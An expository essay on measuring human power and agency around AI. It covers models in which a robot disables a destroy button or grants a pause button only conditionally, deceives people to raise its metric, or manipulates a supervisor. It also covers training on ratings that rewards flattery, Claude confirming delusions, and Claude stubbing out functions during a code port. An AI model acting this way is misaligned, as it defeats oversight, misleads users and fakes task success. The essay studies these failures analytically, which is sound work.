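L = −log2(expected sum over future steps of d^t × 2^(−c × P))

P is aggregate power at step t, d is a discount factor below 1, and c sets how much weight the worst moments get. Suppose a and c are both 1, there is no discounting, and one person has 2 bits on each of two days. The sum is then ½. If the person instead has 4 bits on the first day and none on the second, the sum is about 1.06, so L is lower.

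The robot is more likely to choose actions that lead to a higher L, but it doesn't always choose the best one. Heitzig and Potham expect their metric to miss some important aspects of power, and maximizing it could damage those.

A robot that favours the least powerful may still share unequally. In the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham show that a robot dividing money between two people splits it evenly if each person's power in bits rises in proportion to their money, but may give everything to one of them if power rises with the square of the money.

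### Menus, confirmations and labelled buttons

Most of what is known about how such a robot would behave comes from small mathematical models. In one, the robot decides how many options to offer a person who sometimes picks the wrong one. The person picks the right one with probability e^b/(e^b + k − 1), where k is the number of options and b measures how reliably the person chooses. A robot that maximised channel capacity would offer as many options as possible, whereas one that maximised the human power metric would offer about (e^b − 1)/(z − 1).

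For b = 3 and z = 2, the recommended menu has about 19 options, and a person picks the one they want only 53% of the time. With z = 2, this figure stays at about half for anyone with a b of 3 or more. Heitzig and Potham say that the robot avoids overwhelming people by offering a menu of this size, but few people would call a menu manageable if they picked the wrong option about half the time.

In another model, a person wants the robot to do either A or B and makes a mistake 10% of the time. The robot can require the same answer k times in a row, and it starts again if the answers differ. Each answer takes one step, and γ is 0.99. If the robot obeys the first order (k = 1), C is 0.891. If it asks for one confirmation (k = 2), C rises to 0.964, because the robot catches most mistakes. If it asks for two (k = 3), C falls slightly to 0.958, because the delay and the extra chances of a mistake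 lower C by more than catching the remaining errors raises it. The best choice is therefore k = 2.

The 2025 version of this model gave k = 3 for the same error rate and discount, because it didn't count the time taken by the first attempt. The difference matters little here, but it shows how much the predicted behaviour depends on details of the model.

The robot also has a reason to commit itself openly, since it does best when the person knows what each button does. The 2025 paper describes a robot that can do task A or task B and has two buttons. If it openly commits to doing A when the person presses button 1 and B when they press button 2, a person who chooses perfectly gets whichever task they want, and I is 1. If it plans a response to each button but keeps the plan secret, the person has to guess, and I is −1. If it ignores the buttons and does A, I is 0. These cases match the three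 lamp panels, with two options instead of four.

In the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham prove a more general result for one perfectly rational person and a robot that can commit to any plan. The robot does at least as well by committing to whatever it would have done anyway, because the person can then plan around it. For similar reasons, they expect the robot to follow social norms. If drivers expect one another to keep right, a robot that keeps right helps everyone get where they want to go.

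### Pausing, destroying and other drastic options

A person might want to pause the robot or destroy it. A working pause button gives the person one more choice, worth 1 bit in Heitzig and Potham's model, but they lose the robot's help during a pause. Destroying the robot ends its help for good. The robot therefore usually leaves the pause button working and disables the destroy button.

In one simulation, the robot's help raised a person's power from 90 to 100 bits. The robot left the pause button on if it expected less than about a 1-in-11 chance that the person would press it at each opportunity. This limit is lower the more useful the robot expects to be. By the paper's approximation, a robot that expected its help to add 50 bits would disable the button if the chance of a press was above about 1 in 50.

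This is a serious weakness because the calculation uses the robot's own estimate of how useful it is, and people most need to stop the robot when that estimate is wrong. AUP, by contrast, penalised agents for disabling their off switch. Heitzig and Potham suggest having the robot assume that it might break down or become corrupted at any step, and count human power as negative once it is corrupted. They propose this mainly to discourage dependence on the robot and to protect people if it fails, and their results on the two buttons don't include this change.

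The 2025 paper applies similar reasoning to a pill that causes a permanent coma. Having the pill adds an option, but taking it removes nearly all the others. For a person who can attain 100 goals, the robot hands over the pill only if the chance at each step that they will take it is below about one in a million. In both cases the robot grants a drastic option only when it expects the person not to use it. That protects people from harming themselves on impulse, but it also overrules someone who has thought carefully and still wants the robot gone.

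The robot can also end up with more power than the people it helps. Heitzig and Potham imagine a row of boxes full of switches that control different parts of the world. People can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches in each box, and only the robot can read the rest. The robot opens a box, hands over the switches people can read, and moves on to the next box, because handing over the others would only cause delay. If the next box opens only after someone has flipped the robot's switches, the robot flips them. Human power rises with every box, while a growing part of the world depends on switches that no person can read. Heitzig and Potham think it debatable whether this is a problem as long as human power keeps rising, but on the epistemic conception it clearly is one.

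### A key, a door and five training runs

The 2025 paper includes one experiment, in a small gridworld. A simulated person wanted to reach a square behind a locked door, and only the robot could fetch the key. The robot didn't know which square the person wanted, so every open square counted as a possible goal.

In the first stage of training, the simulated person learned how to reach each possible goal, assuming that the robot would take the least helpful action it hadn't ruled out. In the second stage, the robot learned to raise long-term human power, using the first stage as its model of the person. In all five training runs, it went to the key, picked it up, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

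A robot rewarded only for opening doors would have no reason to take the last step, clearing the doorway. But the test used one map and one person, whose behaviour the robot had learned in advance. It didn't involve menus, confirmations, pause buttons or the division of power among several people. Heitzig and Potham plan to develop methods for larger worlds and call for independent attempts to make the approach fail.

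### When false beliefs raise measured power

Since the metric depends on what people believe, a robot can raise it by changing their beliefs, and true beliefs don't always give the highest score. The 2025 paper works through an example with two perfectly rational people, each with one goal. Each can cooperate or defect:

| What the two people do | Chance that each attains their goal |
|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 75% each |
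| One cooperates, the other defects | 33% for the cooperator, 100% for the defector |
| Both defect | 17% each |

Each person does better by defecting if they expect the other to cooperate, and by cooperating if they expect the other to defect. If both have correct beliefs, one cooperates and the other defects. But if the robot convinces each of them that the other will defect, both cooperate. With z = 2 and a = 1, P is −3.3 when their beliefs are correct and −1.8 when both are deceived, so the robot gains 1.5 bits by deceiving them.

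Heitzig and Potham doubt that this is clearly undesirable, because it happens only when it raises aggregate human power. The deceived pair do get a more equal result, and their average chance of success rises from 67% to 75%. But they now depend on the robot to keep deceiving them. Once they see each other cooperate, each has a reason to defect next time, so the robot has to mislead them again. Each is also wrong about what the other will do, and the metric counts this loss of predictive ability as a gain in power.

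They suggest subtracting a penalty for the gap between what people believe about one another and what the robot expects them to do. This would also give the robot a reason to share its forecasts. The designer would then have to decide how many bits of power an accurate belief is worth, which the original conditions don't determine.

### When the model of the person is wrong

The metric's advantage over channel capacity depends on the robot's model of what people know and how they choose. Suppose the robot shuffles the panel, posts the new wiring on a website and assumes that everyone has read it. If nobody has, people press at random and I is −2. But the robot calculates I as 2, the same as channel capacity, and finds no loss.

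Smaller errors also matter. If the robot estimates a person's b as 4 when it is really 3, it offers about 54 options instead of 19. The person then picks the option they want 27% of the time instead of 53%.

Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models, a result they call "wishful thinking". A robot that overestimates what people understand will rate their power as high and have little incentive to explain anything. For the lamp panel, a designer could catch the error by asking people to light a particular lamp and counting how often they succeed. Such a trial is much harder to run on a power grid or a banking system, where a mistake can do lasting damage.

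## An adviser that changes what its user wants

An AI can leave people just as able to attain any goal they might have, and still change which goals they actually have.

Suppose a retired man has an assistant that plans his Saturdays. At first he asks about equally often for a hike, a choir rehearsal, a meal with friends and a film at home. The assistant arranges whatever he asks for and suggests something for the following week. It describes films a little more warmly because they have earned good ratings in the past. A year later he asks for a film 97% of the time and for each of the others 1% of the time. The assistant has met every request, and almost nothing has changed physically.

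Most of the measures described so far would not detect a problem. AUP would impose little penalty, because the assistant's own abilities have hardly changed. The man could still go hiking if he asked, so his empowerment and his score on the human power metric are both 2 bits before and after. Effective empowerment depends on how he normally behaves, so it falls from 2 bits to about 0.24, but it would fall just as far if he had come to love films on his own. Turner's non-obstruction test comes closest to detecting the problem, because this assistant leads people to the sofa even if they started out wanting to hike. But a teacher who turns a pupil's interest from football to physics might fail that test too.

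The assistant can now predict the man's request 97% of the time, up from 25%. The man can also guess his next request, but only because his requests hardly vary, not because he has become better at predicting them. A year ago he could not have forecast that he would lose interest in hiking, or that the suggestions would cause this.

### When following intent is not enough

An aligned AI is often defined as one that does what people intend, or that avoids actions they would judge to be bad. In *Position*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2024) argue that this is insufficient even if the AI is truthful, because the AI can influence what people intend. They also distinguish feeling in control from being in control. For most of human history the feeling was a good enough guide, but an AI could reduce people's real control without making them feel less in control, and without seeking power.

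They conclude that designers may need to protect people's long-term agency as a separate objective. In a 2023 version, they made the stronger claim that AI systems aligned only with intent were guaranteed to reduce human agency.

By agency they mean the ability to choose goals that serve one's future well-being, free from domination by others and with the means to achieve them. Their formula lists a person's possible goals and gives each a number f for how much it contributes to that person's agency:

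agency score of an action = sum over goals of U × (f after the action)

U is 1 if the goal contributes at least as much as before. If it contributes less, U is a penalty factor chosen by the designer, as low as minus infinity if no loss is acceptable. The AI considers this score, summed over everyone affected, together with the reward for its task.

Suppose hiking contributes 0.5 to the man's agency and films contribute 0.8. Advice that changed these to 0.4 and 0.9 would leave the plain total at 1.3, but with a penalty factor of −1 on hiking, it scores 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. Saying nothing scores 1.3, so the AI says nothing. However, the factor multiplies what remains of the goal, not what the person has lost. If the advice instead reduced hiking's contribution to 0, with films still at 0.9, it would score 0.9. A negative factor therefore gives the AI a higher score for destroying a goal than for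 damaging it. A designer could fix this by subtracting a multiple of the loss.

Choosing f is harder. If f were the chance of success, as in the human power metric, hiking would keep its full value, because the man could still hike if he wanted to. For f to capture the effect of the advice, it has to depend on how likely he is to want to hike in future, which requires predicting how his wishes will change.

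### A small nudge, repeated

Mitelut and colleagues also simulated a person who repeatedly chose among four actions that were equally rewarding in the long run. The value of each action drifted at random, while an AI worked out the best action and nudged that action's value. Each nudge was 1/200 the size of the random changes. Within 10,000 steps, one action had displaced the other three. The result was similar when the AI used a fixed record of the person's original values.

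A nudge this small can matter because random changes mostly cancel out. If each random change is of size 1, 10,000 of them typically move a value by about 100. The same number of nudges of size 1/200, all in one direction, move it by 50.

The simulated person could not get bored, notice the nudges or object to them, so the narrowing follows almost directly from the set-up. We can't infer from it how often real advice has this effect. But the person collected much more reward with the AI than without it, so anyone who judged the AI by reward alone would have kept it. This supports measuring agency separately from reward.

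The 2023 version also claims that people lose power when others can predict what they will do, but that depends on how others use the prediction. A baker who knows that a customer comes every Monday can save her a loaf or raise the price on Mondays.

### Who should judge the effect on agency?

The 2023 version concludes that AI systems, not humans, must increasingly judge how AI affects human agency. People's own judgement is unreliable here because the AI may have altered it. The man with the films, for example, would probably say he is happy with his Saturdays.

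The user may be a poor judge, but that doesn't mean an AI should decide. An AI judge would need a list of goals and a value of f for each one. If these were wrong, people couldn't correct them once their judgement had stopped counting. Heitzig and Potham's warning about "wishful thinking" also applies, since an AI could overestimate how much agency people have left.

An experiment can provide evidence without relying on either judge. Suppose the company turns off the suggestions for a random half of its users. After a year, 80% of the users with suggestions ask mostly for films, compared with 30% of those without. The suggestions shifted the choices of about half of the users who received them. People still have to decide whether this is bad, but the company can ask people who never used the assistant.

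One reader objected that people value agency, so an AI that learned human values properly would protect it anyway. Mitelut replied that agency needs priority over other values, because an AI that traded it off against them would gradually wear it down. The objection is reasonable if the AI learns people's values before it has influenced them. But an AI that keeps learning from the man will eventually learn that he doesn't care about hiking.

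### Steering the supervisor

An impact penalty can give an AI a reason to change what people want. In a test case known as supervisor manipulation, an AI gets one task a day. It works out that its supervisor will probably ask it the next day to cause an ice age. It can wait for that request, or it can manipulate her into asking it to set the table for lunch instead.

Suppose any completed task scores 1, the weight m is 1, and the impacts are 10 for the ice age, 0.1 for setting the table and 0.2 for the manipulation. If the AI waits, obeying tomorrow would score 1 − 10 = −9, so its best choice then is to refuse, which scores 0. Manipulating her scores 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7, so the AI manipulates her.

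A stepwise baseline helps only if the AI doesn't plan ahead. An AI that considers only tonight's penalty gains nothing by changing tomorrow's task, but one that adds up future penalties still benefits. An idle AI would ignore tomorrow's order, so carrying it out would count as a large impact.

Some people might welcome the manipulation if millions of users had such an AI and none of them could be trusted with the power to cause an ice age, though the AI could protect the world equally well by openly refusing. The manipulation is harder to defend if the supervisor represents everyone affected, as in a climate project they have all agreed on.

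In the converse case, the AI gets people to make the large change themselves. Suppose its task score is 1 for filling the world with self-copying machines and 0.95 for making a tasty sandwich. If the AI released the machines itself, the impact would be 10, so it would make the sandwich instead. But if the measure ignores everything that people do, the AI can persuade them to build the machines and score almost 1.

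Turner's *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures* describes a trade-off between these failures. If an AI is held responsible for all the effects people have, it becomes what Turner calls "clingy" and has a reason to stop them from making large changes. If it is held responsible only for what it does itself, it can use people as scapegoats.

An inaction baseline avoids the trade-off in simple cases. As in the sushi test, it ignores what people would have done anyway, but it counts the machines because people would not have built them without the AI's persuasion. The supervisor's order is harder because she needs the AI to carry it out. She would have given the order even if the AI had been idle, but it would not have been carried out, so the AI is penalised for obeying her. Designers could limit the AI's ability to predict her orders or influence her, or give it a separate reason to accept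 her decisions.

### Whose preferences should the AI serve?

Another option is to count a change in what someone wants as an impact. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) says that an AI influences people if their preferences develop differently than they would have if the AI had done nothing. But a ban on all influence is too strict. In most of the paper's examples, it leaves the AI with no permitted action, and it would rule out tutors and therapy chatbots, whose purpose is to influence people.

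Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing which of a person's preferences count when those preferences can change. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and rates the first one −100. Seeing it makes him a believer, and he rates each later one +100. After three theories the total is +100, so an AI that maximizes the sum of his ratings as he gives them will convert him. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one.

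| Preferences the AI serves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The AI converts Bob |
| Those the person has at the end | Any influence is acceptable if the person ends up pleased |
| Those the person had at the start | The AI makes Derek a poet and keeps him one, though he now hates it |
| Those the person would have had without the AI | The AI can't help people improve their preferences, and still makes Derek a poet |
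| Those the person has at each moment, with all influence banned | The AI can often do nothing |
| Those the person has now, ignoring the future | The AI offers clickbait, which pleases people now and costs it their trust later |
| One set that the designers consider correct | The designers have to choose the set, and serving it may still change the person |
| Every set the person could come to have | The AI acts only if all of them agree, so it leaves Bob alone but may never help anyone |

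Carroll and colleagues propose the last rule, which requires the AI to do at least as well as inaction, judged by every set of preferences the person could come to have. It closely resembles non-obstruction and is safe for the same reason, but it forbids any action that is worse than inaction by even one of those sets of preferences.

The ratings alone aren't enough to determine the right rule. If Bob dreads his first piano lesson and comes to love playing, his ratings could be the same as in the conspiracy example, yet many people would want the AI to encourage him.

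Developers commonly train language models on human ratings. This resembles the rule that uses the user's preferences at the end, because people rate an answer after reading it. A model can therefore get a better rating by flattering them or hiding information from them.

### Evidence from real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The team considers people disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. This definition concerns what happens to people rather than what they can do, so it could cover the man with the films even though he could still go hiking.

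Because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, the researchers mostly rated each conversation's potential to distort beliefs, values or actions, from none to severe. They also looked for signs of actual distortion, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written.

| Kind of distortion | Example of severe potential | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs of actual distortion |
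|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user relies on Claude for all moral judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many parts of life | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

These rates are low, but at 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, compared with under 1% for software development. Claude called partners "toxic" or wrote complete romantic messages, usually because users had asked for a verdict or a script. Some users who sent such messages later wrote "it wasn't me".

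The researchers also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were also above average when users actually adopted a false belief, which makes sense if they didn't know it was false. Ratings were well below average for actual distortions of values or actions, but the researchers identified those partly by the user's regret. The ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated different answers.

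In the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The study could not determine whether the increase came from changes in Claude, in how people used it, or in who left ratings.

Claude also classified the conversations. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but this is a weak test on a four-level scale. A classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level in all but the severe cases.

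The study examined each conversation separately, so it could not follow a change that took a year. It also counted a case as actual distortion of values only if the user adopted a value from Claude and then expressed regret or discomfort about it. Users who were happy with their new values were not counted, so finding no cases is weak evidence that Claude doesn't change people's values.

### Teaching, persuasion and manipulation

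Teachers, friends and books also change what people want, and an AI that prevented this would do harm. Ammann argues in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones.

Many definitions distinguish manipulation from persuasion by its secrecy. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes persuasion as an open appeal to someone's capacity to deliberate, and manipulation as covertly undermining their decisions. For example, an AI agent may tell someone to stand up because their vital signs suggest a health risk, but the same advice may be manipulation if its main purpose is to meet an insurer's requirements. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) similarly describes manipulation as pursuing an undisclosed objective that the user hasn't agreed to.

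The assistant that recommends films has no such objective; it only learned which descriptions lead to good ratings. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as deliberately subverting honesty, transparency and autonomy, so the assistant's influence would probably not count. It fits better under the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which requires only that the influence serves some goal and that the person isn't fully aware of it. The report contrasts this with rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments and leads people to authentically endorse their new beliefs. Endorsement alone would be a poor test, because successful manipulation can produce it too.

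Ammann looks instead at how the change came about and compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something about jazz and spends weeks listening to it. Elsa joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. Finley watches jazz videos that a recommendation system keeps offering. Daniel directed the change and could have stopped at any point, while the cult took most of that control away from Elsa. Finley is somewhere in between, and so is the man with the films.

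A reader objected that people might want some changes they can't safely stop halfway, like crossing a hanging bridge. Ammann accepted that this standard would sometimes rule out good changes, but feared much worse results without it.

Secrecy and control both depend on what the person knows, which suggests testing whether the influence would still work if the AI explained beforehand how it works and where it is likely to lead. A piano teacher can tell a pupil that a year of lessons will change what she listens for, and this may make her keener to start. The assistant could tell the man that people who get its suggestions usually stop asking for hikes. He might keep the suggestions or turn them off, but he could predict their likely effect on him. If the warning would stop the suggestions from working, their effect depended on his not knowing what they would do.

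Knowing about the influence doesn't resolve every conflict. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to order fast food anyway. Even if the assistant has hidden nothing and has not influenced her, it must go against one of her wishes. Alice could have made this easier by telling the assistant at the start what to do if she changed her mind, for instance to wait a day and ask again.

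## Code and proofs that work but that people do not understand

An AI can change how well people understand the things they rely on without changing what they want. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used an AI to translate Bun, a tool that runs and packages JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun has more than 22 million downloads a month. Translating its 535,496 lines of Zig took 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

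Sumner created Bun and now works at Anthropic, which bought the project in December 2025. Anthropic also makes Claude, the AI that did the translation. The main account of the port therefore comes from someone with an interest in its success.

### How Sumner checked the port

Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, not Zig, so Sumner could run the same tests on the old program and the new one. The tests make more than a million checks on each operating system. Sumner adopted the new code only when every test passed on all six platforms, and he did not delete or skip any tests.

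Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy translated a file, and two others, which saw only the resulting code changes, looked for errors in them. Sumner watched the output and, when a mistake kept recurring, changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. For example, when Claude took an instruction to make the code compile as permission to replace faulty functions with empty stand-ins, Sumner told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

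A port is supposed to leave a program's behaviour unchanged, and this one nearly did. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, switched to the new Bun on June 17. It started 10% faster on Linux, but otherwise, Sumner writes, "barely anyone noticed". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) searched inside an installed copy of Claude Code to find evidence of the switch. The port would score very low on a measure of outward change and very high on a measure of altered text, since it added about a million lines. Neither score depends on whether Bun's maintainers can still predict what the program will do and change it when they want to.

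### What the maintainers can predict and change

Sumner thinks the team can understand the Rust code, because anyone who understands the Zig code also understands a mechanical translation of it. The new code keeps the structure of the old, and often its comments. Sumner read a lot of the two versions side by side, but nobody could have read everything in the time available. At 400 lines an hour, reading the roughly 780,000 lines of Rust would take 1,950 hours, or almost a year of 40-hour weeks. Sumner doesn't report any test of how well the team understands the result.

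The port's errors count against the claim. Sumner lists 19 known cases where the port broke something that used to work, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the old program had a check that also added a file to a list. The Rust version looked almost identical, but Rust removes that kind of check from the released program, so the file was no longer added. A maintainer who relied on knowledge of the old code would have confidently made the wrong prediction.

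In other ways the port made Bun easier to predict. A Zig programmer has to write an instruction to release memory wherever one is needed, and forgetting it causes a leak. Rust can release memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many related mistakes. When the team built the same project 2,000 times in a row, the old version ended up using 6,745 megabytes of memory and the new one 609. The team had tried to fix this leak in Zig but hadn't been confident enough to adopt the change. This is some evidence that people can now make changes to Bun that they couldn't safely make before.

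That ability may depend on having the AI. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely describes meeting Sumner while US export controls had made Fable, the Claude model behind the port, unavailable. Maintainers who knew Bun before the port could presumably still have repaired it by hand. Someone who joined later and had only changed the code through an AI might have had to wait.

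### Knowing that a theorem is true

Unlike tests, a mathematical proof covers every case, including those no one thought to test. A computer can check that each step of a proof follows from the ones before, so people can be almost certain that a theorem is true without knowing why.

The sum of the first n odd numbers is n². For example, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16, which is 4². Someone can use this formula safely knowing only that a computer has checked a proof of it. To see why it holds, they can picture a square of dots that grows by adding an L-shaped border of 3 dots, then 5, then 7. The picture also lets them extend the idea to cubes. A growing cube of dots gains layers of 7, 19 and 37, so 1 + 7 + 19 + 37 = 64, which is 4³.

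In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration about this difference, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but object to AI companies using such problems as a benchmark, because solving them is only "a tool and proxy" for understanding. A famous solution used to be a reliable sign of new ideas, which mathematicians would then discuss and simplify until a student could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that AI will produce solutions faster than anyone can discuss and simplify them, and that mathematicians will no longer pass ideas on to one another.

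When an AI proves a theorem in a way people don't understand, whether they have lost anything depends on the baseline. Compared with before the proof, they understand no less and know one more true statement. They have lost something only compared with a world where mathematicians eventually solved the problem themselves and learned from the attempt.

Gowers (2026) gives an example of such learning in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*. At about 11, Timothy Gowers, who later won a Fields Medal, tried to prove part of Fermat's Last Theorem by showing that the difference between successive cubes (7, 19, 37 and so on, as in the growing cube) is never itself a cube. The attempt failed, but he noticed that the differences between those differences (12, 18, 24 and so on) go up by 6 each time. When the topic came up in lessons years later, he understood it much better than someone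 meeting it for the first time.

Gowers still declined to sign. Some mathematicians solve problems mainly in order to understand, while others value understanding mainly because it helps them solve problems. Gowers didn't want to tell the second group that their attitude was wrong, but he agreed that mathematics faces a crisis.

A stronger objection appears in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. He sees a machine-made proof that a computer has checked as another tool of this kind. The other respondent, Levent Doğan, agrees with the medallists about the value of understanding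 but points out that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers they publish.

AI can also help people understand an AI's proof. One of OpenAI's proofs in 2026 settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Aaronson, in *Podcast about the Topic*, reports that Dana Moshkovitz studied it closely with several other experts and GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model. Moshkovitz then explained it in two whiteboard talks. But this was the most celebrated proof in a large release, and few of the others will get that much expert attention.

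### A conference that asks authors to explain

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now requires evidence that authors understand their own papers. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* explains that AI makes it much easier to solve an important open problem without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. Authors who do this couldn't answer basic questions after a talk, and the conference exists partly so that researchers can learn from one another.

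STOC 2027 allows authors to use AI, but each paper needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which a visible human author explains the main ideas and difficulties. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. They don't have to watch the videos. The public list of STOC submissions has 1,665 papers, so at 25 minutes each, watching every video once would take about 694 hours, or about seven hours for each of the 99 committee members.

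A video is a weak test of the ability the committee is worried about. Viewers can't interrupt it to ask questions, and the rules let authors use AI to organise the presentation and prepare the slides. An author could rehearse an explanation without being able to go beyond it. The requirement probably works better as a deterrent to submitting many papers, since each one needs its own talk.

### How AI help affects what people learn

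People who have never done a task without AI may find it hardest to check an AI's work. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks that required Trio. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Afterward, all of them took a quiz on Trio without AI.

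Programmers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and the others 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper reports a smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The largest difference was on questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the programmers without AI made more mistakes during the tasks and learned from fixing them. The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. But everyone with AI completed the second task, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

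Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted the people with AI by how they used it.

| How the programmer used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
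| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people with no AI, and the 12 in the bottom three averaged about 33%. This suggests that AI help doesn't have to reduce learning if people use it to understand. But the programmers chose how to use the AI, so those who asked good questions might have scored well anyway. The 86% also comes from only two people.

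The experiment measured what people remembered minutes after a short task, and the assistant ran on GPT-4o, now an old model. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with AI agents that write code on their own, because people using those agents don't even have to work out what to ask.

Evidence from ordinary use is harder to interpret. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) found that students scored much higher on assignments where AI was available than on supervised exams without it, but exams also differ from assignments in format, timing and stakes. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that groups of users practiced differently, in a way consistent with AI assistance, but couldn't establish that AI caused the difference.

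### What it would cost to require understanding

People already depend on many things they don't understand. Few programmers read the machine code that a compiler produces from their programs, but they can still steer the computer because the compiler follows documented rules and they can test the result.

Carter notes in *The Legibility Problem* that scientists still don't fully know how the diabetes drug metformin works, although millions of people have taken it over some 70 years. Trials still let doctors predict what it will do for most patients. Carter also notes that the best chess programs often make moves that people can't fully understand, but grandmasters who study those moves play better than any earlier generation. A measure that penalised an AI for every result people couldn't explain would count both the drug and the chess moves against it.

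Paul Christiano has described a dilemma in which an AI proposes a design that seems very good, but people can't understand its justification. They must either accept the design for reasons they can't check or reject it and give up real benefits.

Suppose the design is a water filter that would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, and engineers would need five years to understand the argument that it is safe. If the filter is safe, 5,000 people would die because of the wait. If it has a hidden fault, using it immediately would kill 100,000 people, whereas waiting would let the engineers find the fault first. Using the filter immediately saves more lives on average only if the chance of a fault is below about 5%. But people who can't follow the argument have no good way to estimate that chance, unless they trust the AI's estimate.

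Trials can provide an independent estimate of the failure rate. If 300 randomly chosen filters run for a year without a failure, engineers can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such filters would fail within a year. But engineers learn little from this about a fault that appears after ten years or affects every filter at once when the water chemistry changes. Trials are therefore a better substitute for understanding when failures appear early and do limited harm.

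Carter proposes building separate systems to translate AI findings into terms scientists can use, instead of slowing AI research. These systems would make it easier to require an explanation, but people would also need to know whether the explanation was true. Letting an AI proceed only when people say they understand its design rewards simple, convincing explanations, even false ones.

### Testing what people understand

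One way to avoid rewarding explanations that are merely convincing is to test what people can do after hearing them. For Bun, the team could give maintainers 50 short programs and ask them to predict what Bun will do with each one before they run it. If the port changed 1% of Bun's behaviour, a random set of 50 would have only about a 40% chance of including a changed case, so the team should include many cases where Zig and Rust are known to differ. Both versions still exist, so half the maintainers could make predictions about the Zig version and half about the Rust version.

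Forecasts alone don't show whether maintainers can still steer a program, because a program that always does the same useless thing is easy to predict, like the panel on which every switch lights lamp 1. The team could also test steering directly by asking maintainers to add a small feature and recording how long they take and whether the result works.

A third test is to plant errors in the code and see whether people find them. Suppose someone plants 20 errors, and the maintainers find 15 of those along with 6 real ones that nobody knew about. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the 6 are about three quarters of all the real errors, so about 2 remain. This assumption may not hold for AI-written code, since its errors can look more plausible than the ones people think of planting.

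It can be hard to make sure people take such tests without AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did in the second pilot, despite clearer warnings. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, instead brought students into supervised sessions.

A ban on all AI may also be the wrong condition. It suits a team worried about losing access, as happened with Fable, but a team worried that its AI is wrong could let maintainers use a different AI, because they would probably have one in a real emergency.

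Reviewers could adapt the planted error to mathematics by removing one of a theorem's conditions, so that the theorem becomes false, and asking the author in a live conversation which step of the proof now fails. An author who had only memorised an explanation would probably struggle, while one who understood the proof might need only a few minutes.
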